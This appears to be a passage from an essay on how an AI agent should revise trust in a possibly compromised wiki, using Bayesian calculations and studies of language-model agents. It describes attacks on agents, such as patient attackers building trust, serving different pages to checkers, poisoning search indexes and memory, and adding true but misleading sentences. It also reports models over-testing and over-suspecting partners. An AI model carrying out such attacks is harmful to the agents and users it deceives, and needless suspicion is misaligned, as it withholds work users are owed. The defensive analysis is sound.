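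The attacker also has some control over L. Each page it alters is a chance to get caught, so a patient attacker can leave most pages unaltered. If it leaves a visible trace on one page in twenty, L is about 0.95. If it alters nothing until the page that matters, L is 1, and the clean pages before that one give the agent no evidence about whether an attacker is present.

L can even exceed 1. The detector wrongly flags 2.5% of sound pages, so a sound wiki should trigger it occasionally. An attacker who publishes only pages that pass the same detector would never trigger it. L for that attacker is 1/0.975, or about 1.03, so a hundred unflagged pages in a row multiply the odds that such an attacker is at work by nearly 13.

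An agent rarely knows which sort of attacker it faces. Suppose the probability of compromise is 80%, and careless attackers (L = 0.5) and perfectly patient ones (L = 1) are equally likely to have compromised the wiki. The odds of a careless attacker, a patient attacker and a sound wiki are then 2:2:1. Ten clean pages make a careless attacker very unlikely, but the odds of a patient attacker to a sound wiki remain 2:1. The probability of compromise therefore falls to about 67% and stays there, because clean pages are no evidence against a patient attacker.

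### Three explanations for a quiet wiki

So far the wiki has been either sound or compromised throughout, but a compromise can also end. After the alarm, the agent might divide its credence among three explanations: the alarm was false, the compromise was real but is now over, or the compromise is continuing quietly. The numbers are invented, but they keep the earlier 20% chance that the page was sound.

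The agent then reads ten clean-looking pages, none of which mentions version 4.2. A sound wiki always produces such pages. The table shows what happens if a quiet attacker would produce each one with probability 0.5 or 0.95.

| | Before the ten pages | After, at 0.5 a page | After, at 0.95 a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm was false | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| The compromise was real and has ended | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
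| The compromise is continuing quietly | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.37 |
| **The wiki is sound now** | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.63 |
| **4.2 fixes the flaw** | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

With the easily detected attacker, the ten clean pages leave almost no doubt that the wiki is clean now. But they raise the credence in Monday's claim only from 0.60 to 0.70, and a thousand more wouldn't raise it further. Clean pages are equally likely from now on whether the alarm was false or the compromise was real but has ended, so the odds between those two explanations stay at 2:3. This caps the probability of a false alarm at 0.4. Monday's claim is certain if the alarm was false and has even odds if the compromise was real, which gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

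With the attacker who is harder to detect, ten clean-looking pages do little to restore either belief. The chance that the next page is false is about 4% if the attacker falsifies one page in ten regardless of subject, but 37% if the attacker has been waiting to falsify that particular page. An agent can therefore reasonably use the wiki for installation instructions while refusing to rely on it when deciding whether to drop a firewall rule.

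The agent can get past the ceiling by asking again. Suppose the maintainers recheck the entry and write again that 4.2 fixes the flaw. The agent can judge this new report by the wiki's present condition. In the table's middle column, the new report would raise the agent's credence above 0.99. In the right-hand column, the credence would reach 0.77, assuming that an attacker who was still there would repeat the claim. Rereading the old sentence doesn't count, because what an attacker wrote can remain after the attacker is removed.

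### Counting good reports

A common way to track trust is much simpler than this. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score for online markets, where strangers have to decide whether to deal with each other. With g good outcomes and b bad ones on record:

score = (g + 1)/(g + b + 2)

A source with no record scores 0.5. A source with ten good reports and one bad one scores 11/13, or about 0.85. The formula comes from the same family of distributions that Merdes and colleagues used for trust in Olsson's model. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) adapts it to language-model agents that negotiate repeatedly with a group containing a covert adversary.

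The 0.85 figure is wrong for the wiki because it estimates how often the source will be right, and it would be the same whether the bad report came first, last or in the middle. An agent that used it would be relying on one number to judge whether the next page will be accurate, whether the wiki is compromised now, and whether Monday's claim is true.

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, trace the problem to the model's assumption that each partner has a fixed probability of success, which makes every past outcome equally informative about the next. A strategic source violates this assumption because its honesty depends on what it would gain by lying and whether it expects anyone to check. The score also requires knowing how each transaction turned out. A buyer can check the goods by opening the parcel,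 but an agent that has read ten clean-looking pages knows only that it noticed nothing wrong, so it should not count them as ten successes.

One popular repair is a forgetting factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the old counts each time a new outcome arrives. It makes the score respond much faster when a good source turns bad. ElSalamouny and colleagues give an example with a factor of 0.5. After five successes, the score is 0.86 without forgetting and 0.75 with it. A single failure then lowers the first score to 0.75 and the second to just under 0.5.

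It also makes the score recover faster after a lie. Suppose a source with a long spotless record has a score of 0.75, the highest that a factor of 0.5 allows. One lie drops it to 0.50, and five good reports bring it back to 0.74. An attacker could repeat this cycle of one lie and five good reports indefinitely. With a factor closer to 1, the attacker needs more good reports to recover, but the agent is also slower to notice the lie. ElSalamouny and colleagues observe that the literature gives no method for choosing the factor.

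They prefer a hidden Markov model, in which a source moves between unobserved states and behaves differently in each. In their example, a source in the good state has a 1% chance of moving to the bad state at each step, and in the bad state it fails 95% of the time. The three explanations for the quiet wiki are a simple case of the same idea.

Allowing for new takeovers also limits how far clean pages can lower suspicion. Suppose there is a 1% chance before each page that an attacker takes over a sound wiki, and that attackers never leave. If a compromised wiki looks clean half the time, the agent's suspicion can't fall below about 1%, however many clean pages it reads. If it looks clean 95% of the time, the limit is 19%. But a hidden Markov model treats takeovers as chance events, while an attacker can choose when to act and will probably do so when trust is high.

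### Trust built up in order to exploit it

Jøsang and Ismail describe a real case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales. The ratings made them seem trustworthy until the buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through. Jøsang and Ismail conclude that a reputation is an asset that its owner can cash in through a single high-gain fraud.

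*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a party deciding whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain and who can demonstrate reliability only through actions. The second party benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations it benefits from later exploiting that reputation. So the agent should expect a run of good behaviour both from an honest source and from a dishonest one that is still building its reputation.

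There is some evidence that gaining trust is worth this effort when the victim is a language model. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), models dealt with a simulated customer whose initial trust the experimenters varied. The models lied about equally often whatever the customer's trust, 24% to 25% of the time when nobody had told them to lie. But a more trusting customer was less likely to detect a lie, and the lie was more likely to succeed. Trust that started higher also fell further afterwards. These results come from one simulated customer with a fixed policy, so the size of the effect could be quite different for other agents.

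An agent can defend itself by asking how much an attacker would lose by letting it see each honest report. Jøsang and Ismail similarly suggest giving more weight to feedback on expensive transactions, so that a seller can't build a rating from trivial sales. Suppose the wiki correctly warns users about a different flaw, one that the suspected attacker is known to exploit. An attacker in control of the wiki would lose victims by leaving that warning up. If the attacker would leave it up only one time in ten, L is about 0.1 for that page, and two such pages lower the odds of compromise more than 85 pages with an L of 0.95. An accurate page about changing the font should hardly count, because an attacker loses nothing by leaving it up.

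This helps only if the agent has some idea of what the attacker wants. It also doesn't rule out an attacker who is pursuing one very large gain and can be honest about everything else.

### Why a source can't vouch for itself

All these calculations assume the agent has some way to find out that an input is bad. Without one, it can still build up a track record for the source, but that record is not evidence that the source is reliable. This is the bootstrapping problem again. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* discusses Jonathan Vogel's standard example at length.

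Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. One day it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right. After ten days of doing this without ever looking in the tank, she has counted ten successes and no failures, and she infers that the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne would have recorded the same ten successes with a broken gauge, so L is exactly 1 for every entry in her record. A reputation score would still give the gauge 11/12, or 0.92. An agent makes the same mistake if it saves what the wiki says about each release as a fact and later counts the wiki as having been right. It can do this without noticing if it checks new wiki pages against notes it took from the wiki.

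Vogel's example is awkward for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and the believer has no defeater. If Roxanne's gauge is reliable, each of her steps seems to pass this test, yet her conclusion is clearly unjustified. The case of an agent that has received a warning is simpler because the warning is a defeater, so even a reliabilist would tell the agent not to take the first step.

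Stewart Cohen's problem of "easy knowledge" can arise from a single observation. Someone sees a table that looks red and concludes that it is red. If it is red, it isn't a white table under red lights, so they conclude that too, although they haven't checked the lights. Similarly, an agent could read "fixed" on the wiki, conclude that the flaw is fixed, and then conclude that the entry isn't a false one planted by an attacker.

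With the wiki at r = 0.2, the probability that the page will falsely read "fixed" is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 before the agent reads it. After the agent reads "fixed", the probability that this reading is false is 0.4. Reading "fixed" doubles the probability of this kind of deception, so the agent can't use that reading as a reason to rule it out.

Philosophers agree that such reasoning is flawed but disagree about what to give up. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, presents a dilemma. It seems that people need reason to think perception reliable before they can trust it, and that they can get such reason only by first trusting some perceptions. Together, these requirements would make justified perception impossible. But if people may trust their senses with no prior reason, easy knowledge threatens to follow. McBride (2017), in *The Problem of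 Easy Knowledge*, defends trusting the senses without prior reason and argues that this view can block the bad inference. Adam Elga has raised a related worry about disagreement. Someone who always sides with herself against an equally capable friend could review the record, find that she was "right" every time, and decide that she is the better judge.

Formal models don't remove the difficulty, because their results depend on how they assume an unreliable source behaves. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, such a source asserts claims at random. Suppose the wiki repeats "fixed in 4.2" on ten pages. If an unreliable wiki would choose at random, independently for each page, it would rarely agree with itself ten times, so the repetition is evidence that the wiki is reliable. The agent's credence in the fix rises from 0.60 after one page to 0.996 after ten. But an attacker can paste "fixed" on every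 page whether or not it is true. If the agent assumes an unreliable source would do that, the nine extra pages add no evidence and its credence stays at 0.56.

Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither this model nor Olsson's can produce an accurate estimate of a source's reliability when nobody knows whether its past claims were true. Global updating avoids the errors of local updating, but the agent's initial estimate of reliability keeps its influence, and the agent never uses what it learns about the source to judge the reports. The ten repetitions can outweigh a low initial estimate, but only because of the coins. Merdes and colleagues regard these as deep philosophical problems, not defects of the two models.

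They contrast this with estimating reliability from known outcomes. For example, people learn how accurate a pregnancy test is from trials in which someone eventually found out who was pregnant, not by comparing its results with their own hunches.

### What does carry weight

Permanent distrust also does serious harm, because detectors sometimes flag sound sources. With a detector that wrongly flags 2.5% of sound pages, a sound source has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm in a hundred readings. An agent that never trusted a flagged source again would eventually lose nearly every source it used often. The losses are worst where tampering is rare. If one page in a thousand were compromised, the agent would discard about 28 sound pages for every bad one it discarded.

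The agent can regain trust in a source by asking it questions whose answers the agent already knows from elsewhere. For example, it could run a known exploit against an old version of the library and check the result against the wiki's entry for that version. Unlike Roxanne's ten successes, this test could come out the other way. A sound wiki should pass. If an attacker would have falsified half of such entries, each pass has an L of 0.5, and seven passes take the odds of compromise from 4:1 to below 1:19.

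But this kind of test fails if the attacker can recognize it. A wiki can serve one version of a page to an agent that identifies itself as a security checker and another to everyone else. The test questions should therefore look like the agent's ordinary ones and cover topics the attacker would want to lie about.

An investigation of what happened and news of a repair are also evidence, but they affect different beliefs, as the table shows. The table starts from the same three explanations, with an assumed 95% chance that resetting everyone's access removes an attacker.

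| What the agent learns | Wiki is sound now | 4.2 fixes the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| The maintainers reset all access without investigating | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| The maintainers confirm a break-in and reset all access | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| A log review that catches 90% of break-ins finds none | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Resetting access gives the agent more reason to trust the wiki now than 70 clean pages from a source with an L of 0.95 would, but it doesn't make Monday's claim any more credible. If the maintainers also confirm the break-in, the agent should trust the wiki's future pages but trust Monday's claim less than before, because a false alarm has been ruled out. Only the log review raises confidence in Monday's claim above the ceiling of 0.70, since it is evidence about the past. News of any of these steps also has to reach the agent through a channel that the attacker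 doesn't control. An announcement on the wiki that the wiki is safe again doesn't meet that condition because, like a reading from Roxanne's gauge, it comes from the source in doubt.

Checks take time and money, so an agent needs to know when to stop. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models in 324 simulated collaborations with imperfect partners. Every scenario specified the partner's behaviour and the cost of each action, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each of three steps. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

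Many of the mistakes were too cautious. In 32 scenarios the best choice was to skip an available test of a partner, but Gemini 3.8 Flash bought one in 26 of them and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests couldn't have improved the later decision. In another case, six of the seven paid 0.30 for a test that reduced their expected losses by 0.046. Two models also adjusted to a partner's record in the right direction but started out too suspicious. They chose a contract with extra safeguards after a success, when the basic one was best, and a fully guaranteed one after a failure, when extra safeguards would have been enough.

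Testing the wiki is worthwhile only if some result would change what the agent tells the user. If the agent has already decided to leave the firewall rule in place until someone tests the default settings, it gains nothing by first checking whether the wiki is reliable.

### How models regain trust in a partner

Language models can judge which source is most reliable when given the sources' track records. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models identified the most reliable of four peers more than 90% of the time from the peers' past answers to general-knowledge questions. On much harder science questions, small models did so 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

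*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) examined what happens after a partner fails. Three copies of a model played a survival game with a scripted teammate, D. Each player knew one part of a four-part password. Players could pay a coin to check a part for themselves or volunteer the whole password. A wrong password killed the volunteer, and if nobody volunteered, the game eliminated a player at random. Chen measured trust by how much less a model checked than the same model did without memory of earlier games.

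In one condition, D was wrong in the first game and right in the next ten. A record of ten good reports and one bad scores 0.85. The table gives the average number of checks per game, excluding the game in which D was wrong.

| Model | No memory of D | D always right | D wrong once, then right ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
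| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

Opus and GPT-5.1 regained some of their trust in D. Sonnet checked D no more than it checked a partner with a clean record, while Gemini 3.1 Pro continued to treat D as an unfamiliar partner. Chen found that trust generally recovered more slowly than it had first grown.

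The spacing of failures mattered more than their number. After two consecutive errors by D, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D's part of the password, compared with 24% when the two errors were four games apart. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. A reputation score without forgetting would treat the two records identically, whereas in a hidden Markov model two errors in a row would be stronger evidence of a change of state. But after nine good games, a hidden Markov model would probably also indicate that the bad state was over, and Sonnet and Opus seemed slow to reach that conclusion.

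Constant suspicion was the worst policy in this game. In the conditions where D failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 5.6 times a game and survived 44% of the time, while GPT-5.1 checked 1.9 times and survived 84%. Nearly all of Flash's deaths occurred in games where nobody volunteered. But the game is designed to penalize delay, whereas a user who waits another day for advice about version 4.2 may lose very little. The samples were also small, with ten runs for each failure pattern and five for the partner that never failed.

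Player D made honest mistakes on a fixed schedule. Nobody had tampered with it or warned the other players that it might be compromised. There appear to be no direct tests of how models regain trust in a source after a warning of tampering. Such a test would need separate questions about the source's next claim, its present condition and the claim it made before the warning, since a model could get one right and the others wrong.

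### Clean data and correction in training

The closest evidence on whether clean material can undo the effect of an earlier falsehood comes from training, where false text changes the model itself instead of sitting in its context. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained small open-weight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They then trained some of the models further on ordinary text that left out the affected countries, and others on the true statements.

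Training on ordinary text left most of the falsehoods in place. In two early studies, the models still gave the false answer to 13 and 12 of 24 direct questions. In two others, which used fresh background text, they still asserted 11 and 12 of 12 falsehoods. In one study, the number of prompts that the model answered with the false city rose during the clean training, from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements removed the false answers.

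But models whose answers had been corrected didn't always make correct decisions. In Tian and Rizoiu's game, a model answers seven yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule uses those answers to pick a country's capital from eight cards. In one study, false statements had replaced the true ones during the first round of training. After correction, those models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the rule picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. It picked the right card 88.4% of the time for models that had never seen the falsehoods but received the same correction. When the false statements had been added to the true ones instead of replacing them, the figure after correction was 82.7%.

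These were small models with few training runs. An agent that reads a clean page also isn't retraining itself, so correcting a falsehood in context may well be easier. In a pilot with one corrected model, putting the true fact in the prompt raised its score in the game from 43 to 55 out of 55. Planted entries in agents' long-term memory show a similar resistance to harmless experience. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, found that these entries still took effect in later sessions and that a defensive prompt gave little protection once they were stored.

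## Corroboration from outside the suspect source

Ten clean-looking pages from the wiki raised the agent's credence in Monday's claim from 0.60 to 0.70 at most. One report from another source can raise it more. Suppose a public registry of security flaws, unconnected to the wiki, also lists the flaw as fixed in 4.2. The agent gives the registry the same reliability it gave the wiki before the alarm, r = 0.9, with a = 0.5 (these numbers are also invented). The registry's entry therefore has a likelihood ratio of 19, the same as the wiki page had then.

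The agent's odds on the fix were 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. They rise to 1.5 × 19 = 28.5, which is a credence of 28.5/29.5, or 0.97.

The ten pages supported Monday's claim only by making a false alarm more likely. The registry's entry depends on the fix itself, not on the wiki. If the agent learned for certain that an attacker had written the wiki page, and its confidence in the claim returned to 0.5, the registry's entry alone would raise it to 0.95.

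### Copies and shared attackers

All of this assumes that the registry's staff found out about the fix for themselves. Suppose there is an even chance that they copied the wiki. A copied entry reads "fixed" because the wiki does, whatever the truth. An original entry reads "fixed" with probability 0.95 if the fix is real and 0.05 if it isn't. Together:

probability of the entry if the fix is real = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975

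probability of the entry if it is not = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525

The likelihood ratio is now 0.975/0.525, or 1.86. The odds go from 1.5 to 2.79, and the credence reaches only 0.74.

That is lower than 0.78, the midpoint between 0.60 and 0.97, because agreement is a sign of copying. A copy always matches the wiki, while an original entry would match it 59% of the time, so a match raises the probability of copying from 0.50 to 0.63. An entry reading "not fixed" couldn't be a copy, so it would count fully as independent evidence and lower the credence to 0.07.

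Two sources count as independent if they share neither an origin nor an attacker. They share an origin if one copied the other or both copied a third. They share an attacker if the same adversary could have written to both, even if honest people compiled them separately. Suppose anyone who controls the wiki has an even chance of controlling the registry too, and would repeat the claim there. The agent's credence then reaches 0.73, so a possible shared attacker weakens the corroboration about as much as possible copying does.

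An agent usually can't tell whether reports are independent just by reading them. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, imagines three analysts who predict that a firm will default. One has read its audited accounts, another has payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction with different, detailed arguments, but they all rely on one credit-rating report, so together they provide only one piece of evidence. Bara proves that no method that sees only the reports can distinguish the two situations in general. Independent observers may write nearly identical sentences, and one document can be paraphrased in any number of ways. The agent therefore has to find out where the reports got their information.

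Several reports from one source can still be worth more than one. Two maintainers who tested 4.2 separately on the same machine are both exposed to any fault in the machine, but each could catch the other's mistakes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated what three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each is right 65% of the time. If the reports' errors are uncorrelated, they are worth three independent reports. They are worth 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and one at 1. The common advice to count each source once is therefore right for pure copies but wastes evidence otherwise.

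When the prompt included the correlation and the other parameters, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave almost exactly the right probability in all 998 cases of one comparison. When the prompt described the dependence only in words, they matched that probability in 319 and 435 cases respectively. The mismatches weren't necessarily mistakes, because the models no longer had the information needed to calculate the probability. An agent on the web will usually lack that information too.

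People do allow for sources' shared background when somebody points it out. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, asked 100 people how likely the UK stock market was to crash within six months, and the average answer was 0.29. After participants read statements by three economists, each completely certain of a crash, the average rose to 0.65. The researchers then asked them to suppose that all three economists had attended the same school. The average fell to 0.32 if the school had a bad reputation and to 0.55 if it had an excellent one.

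The fall to 0.55 is the better measure of dependence, because the fall to 0.32 also reflects participants learning that the economists were badly trained. Both falls are in the direction the Bovens–Hartmann model predicts. But Madsen and colleagues didn't measure how participants thought an unreliable economist would behave (the model's parameter a), so we can't tell from their results whether a drop of 0.10 was the right size. Sharing a school is also a much weaker link than copying.

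### Agreement by repetition

An adversary who can publish a claim once can usually publish it several times, and a reader who counts pages will mistake the repetition for agreement. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether language models make this mistake. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and events. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers attached invented sources to the tables and measured how far each source shifted the model's probabilities.

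All 13 models preferred a fact with a source to one without. As a group, they ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. Eleven preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. When asked directly which source was more credible, the models usually gave answers that matched their choices, but in 38 of 195 comparisons their answers significantly favoured the other source. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's description of which sources it trusts.

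Schuster and colleagues then tested three arrangements in which a government agency and social media users contradicted each other. The table shows how far each arrangement moved the models' preferences, on average, compared with when each side supplied a single table.

| How the social media version appeared | Change in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 |
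| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.2 |

In the first two arrangements, every model switched to the social media version, but in the third, the models stayed with the government's version. A second user might provide new evidence, which repeating the same user's table can't do. Yet repeating the table had nearly the full effect, and adding a user without repeating the table had little, so the models were mostly responding to the amount of text.

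Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but it usually didn't restore the original ranking. Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to answer the same way with and without a repeated table, and also prompted it to consider credibility. In a test of government sources against unattributed claims, this cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% and kept 72.5% of the original preference for government sources.

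These were fairly small models from 2024 and 2025 that had to answer without reasoning first, and the two versions were always equally plausible. Stronger models may do better. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested were sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources. It also reports that naming a source changes how much weight a model gives a message, even when nothing verifies that the message came from that source. An attacker can therefore write "according to the national registry" on the wiki instead of repeating a claim.

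*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compares small and large models directly, using false claims about invented people. The table gives the share of these claims that each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports from different outlets | The same three, with a note that they reprint one wire story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
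| phi4 (14B) | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

Identical copies add no evidence, so all three columns should match. The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. The rises for the Gemini models weren't statistically significant, although Flash had little room to rise because it already believed almost any single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overreacted, rejecting claims it would often have accepted from one unlabelled report. It rejected true claims just as firmly. An attacker could exploit this by labelling honest reports as copies of each other.

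Copying is also common without any attacker. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared ownership and syndication. *LaunderBench* (2026) calls it "citation laundering" when a chain of relayed or circular reports passes as independent first-hand support. The paper notes that "X told me" doesn't establish whether X saw the event or only heard about it.

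A model can recognize that two sources share an origin and still treat them as independent. Clinical trials often produce several papers, so Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models count papers or trials. For each of three treatments, they gave GPT-5.5 a report of one trial and two more papers, one from the same trial and one from a different trial. It identified the independent paper in all ten attempts for each treatment. But when a separate prompt asked it to combine the first report with the paper from the same trial, it marked that paper as independent corroboration all five times. In two later cases, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced this error from four calls in five to none. The sample of treatments is small, but the result suggests that an agent could know the registry copies the wiki and still count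 the registry as a second source.

### Attacks by content and the fact-checking defence

Looking for corroboration is also the main defence against pages that mislead without giving any commands. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, uses that phrase for attempts to subvert an agent with false, biased or selective information. A website might promise to refund 90% of a ticket's price after three days. If this is a lie, an agent looking for cheap flights may send money to a thief. Schlichtkrull argues that an agent can't reliably detect such lies from their wording, so it has to do what human fact-checkers do. He proposes five steps, applied here to the wiki:

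1. Choose which claims to check. The agent should check "fixed in 4.2" because the user will act on it, but it can let the wiki's account of the project's logo pass.
2. Search for evidence beyond the page, including earlier fact-checks. The agent looks up the registry, the release notes and the issue tracker.
3. Examine the sources. It finds out who runs each one, how accurate it has been and what its owner might gain from a false entry.
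4. Weigh the claim against the evidence and decide whether to believe it. The agent needs a rule for cases where it finds no evidence or the evidence conflicts.
5. Explain the decision to the user, including which sources it rejected.

Schlichtkrull wrote 60 scenarios in which a search returned a misleading document, and tested whether 19 models would include it in a summary. Without any added text, the models included between 61.7% and 98.3% of the documents. Adding a sentence that refuted the document reduced the range to 3.3% to 76.7%, and adding a critical description of its source instead reduced it to 0% to 50%. With both, the worst model included 31.7% and most included less than 7%. The description of the source worked better than the refutation for every model.

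These results show that models can use a good fact-check, but Schlichtkrull supplied the refutations and source descriptions himself, so they don't show that models can produce one. He notes that the best fact-checking systems of 2024 judged only 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly. Every document was also an attack, so a model that rejected anything with a warning attached would have scored perfectly. Fake charities fooled the models almost every time, and in a real disaster an agent may have to decide before anyone has published the evidence that would expose one.

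### Searching through a poisoned index

The second step fails if the attacker controls what the search returns. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that attackers could plant false data in the sources a fact-checker relies on, and *Fact2Fiction* (2025) demonstrates a poisoning attack on fact-checking agents.

Suppose the agent finds three reports that 4.2 fixes the flaw, each as reliable as the registry. If they are independent of each other and of the wiki, the odds that the fix is real rise to 1.5 × 19 × 19 × 19, or about 10,000, and the agent's credence is above 0.999. But suppose the reports all came through one search index, and there is a 10% chance that an attacker has filled its results with pages that say the flaw is fixed, whether or not it is. The probability of three such reports is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95³ = 0.87 if the fix is real, and just over 0.1 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then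 only 8.7, and the agent's credence is 0.93.

More results from the index can't solve this. A poisoned index would always produce agreement, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.1 = 10, and the credence can't reach 0.94. One registry entry that the agent reached by another route gave a credence of 0.97, which is higher than any number of results from this index could give.

The agent should therefore change how it reaches the information as well as which source it consults. It could open the registry at an address the developer saved in advance, or read the project's code directly. Best of all, it could run the known exploit against version 4.2, since the result doesn't depend on what anyone has written about the fix. Asking a second agent helps much less if that agent uses the same index. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* warns that agents sharing a model family, a document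 collection or an upstream tool may provide much less independent information than their number suggests.

### How many sources a majority needs

An agent that can't tell which of its sources are compromised might follow the majority. Engineers have studied this problem in systems whose components can fail or send false readings. If up to f components may send the same false reading, a majority vote is safe only with at least 2f + 1 components, so that at least f + 1 are sound. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease showed in 1982 that components which must reach agreement by exchanging unsigned messages need at least 3f + 1, because a faulty component can send different messages to different neighbours. An agent comparing sources collects every vote itself, so the 2f + 1 minimum applies.

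Even 2f + 1 sources are enough only if the sound ones never make mistakes. With seven sources, three of them compromised, the majority is right only if all four sound ones are. If each sound source is right 95% of the time, that happens only 81% of the time. With nine sources, three still compromised, the majority is right 97% of the time.

The bound also requires a limit on how many sources the attacker controls, but on the open web an attacker can keep adding sites. Metales and colleagues simulated a system that learned from news reports using simple counting rules. One rule accepted any claim that appeared in at least three reports. This rule blocked every lie told by two colluding outlets, as the bound predicts, but it accepted every lie that an attacker had copied ten times. It accepted only a quarter of true claims, since many had fewer than three reports.

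Another rule required two separate origins and used a detector that recognized 92% of copies. The rule accepted every lie from the colluding pair and 57% of the copied lies. A single missed copy looks like a second origin, and the chance of missing at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, also 57%. Sending more copies therefore raises the attacker's chance of success. Voting is safer when the developer fixes the list of sources beforehand and strangers can't join it.

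Schlichtkrull describes a retrieval defence with a related guarantee. If the attacker has inserted fewer passages than the search returns, the defence ensures that the attacker can't hide the information in the honest passages from the model. The model may still believe the inserted ones.

Voting also gives every report equal weight, regardless of its strength. If two blogs are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined ratio is 9. A registry that contradicts them with a ratio of 19 should outweigh them both, but it would lose a vote two to one.

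### True statements that mislead

Even accurate statements from sound sources don't guarantee a correct conclusion. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models evidence for a decision and added one sentence, written to be true and supported by that evidence. It qualified one step between the evidence and the correct conclusion, so that the step would look weaker than it was, but stated no verdict. The tasks were 1,000 medical questions based on research abstracts and 1,000 pieces of code that might contain a security flaw.

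In one case, a model had correctly classified some code as vulnerable because an attacker could use it to inject HTML. The added note stated that a particular memory write stayed within bounds. The note was true but irrelevant to the HTML flaw, yet the model changed its verdict to "safe" with a confidence of 0.98.

When the attacker could try up to ten sentences, one at a time, it reversed an average of 54.9% of the correct answers from proprietary models and 80.0% of those from open-weight models. It did less well when it had to choose one sentence without seeing how the model responded, reversing 27% to 57% of correct medical answers and 21% to 83% of correct answers about code across ten models.

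Some of these reversals probably reflect unstable answers more than the effect of the targeted qualifications. In a smaller test on GPT-5.6 Luna, with three attempts per question, targeted qualifications reversed 46% of answers, compared with 24% for qualifying a side issue and 19.5% for neutrally restating the evidence. The targeted qualifications were still about twice as effective as either alternative.

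Checking the sentences against the evidence wouldn't have stopped most of the attacks. A judge model found fabricated facts in only 2.6% to 11.9% of the sentences it audited, depending on the task and method. Of the sentences that succeeded after repeated attempts, 83.1% in medicine and 90.9% in code passed this check and also escaped a separate attempt to identify the added text.

Debate raised the share of wrong answers from 50% to 59.5% when Hu and colleagues formed teams of three models and chose cases so that half the teams started out wrong. Among teams that started out right, 23.7% switched to the wrong answer, while only 4.7% of the others recovered. These were deliberately hard cases in which the attack had already fooled one member. All three members had read the added sentence, so their agreement had a shared origin, like that of three reports from one index.

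Fact-checking confirms individual statements, but a conclusion also depends on how those statements support or weaken it. When a statement is added, the agent should ask which reason it removes and whether the conclusion relied on that reason. The note about memory removed a reason to suspect one kind of flaw, but the verdict was based on a different kind. With a record of reasons like the one Doyle's system keeps, the verdict would have stayed in place.

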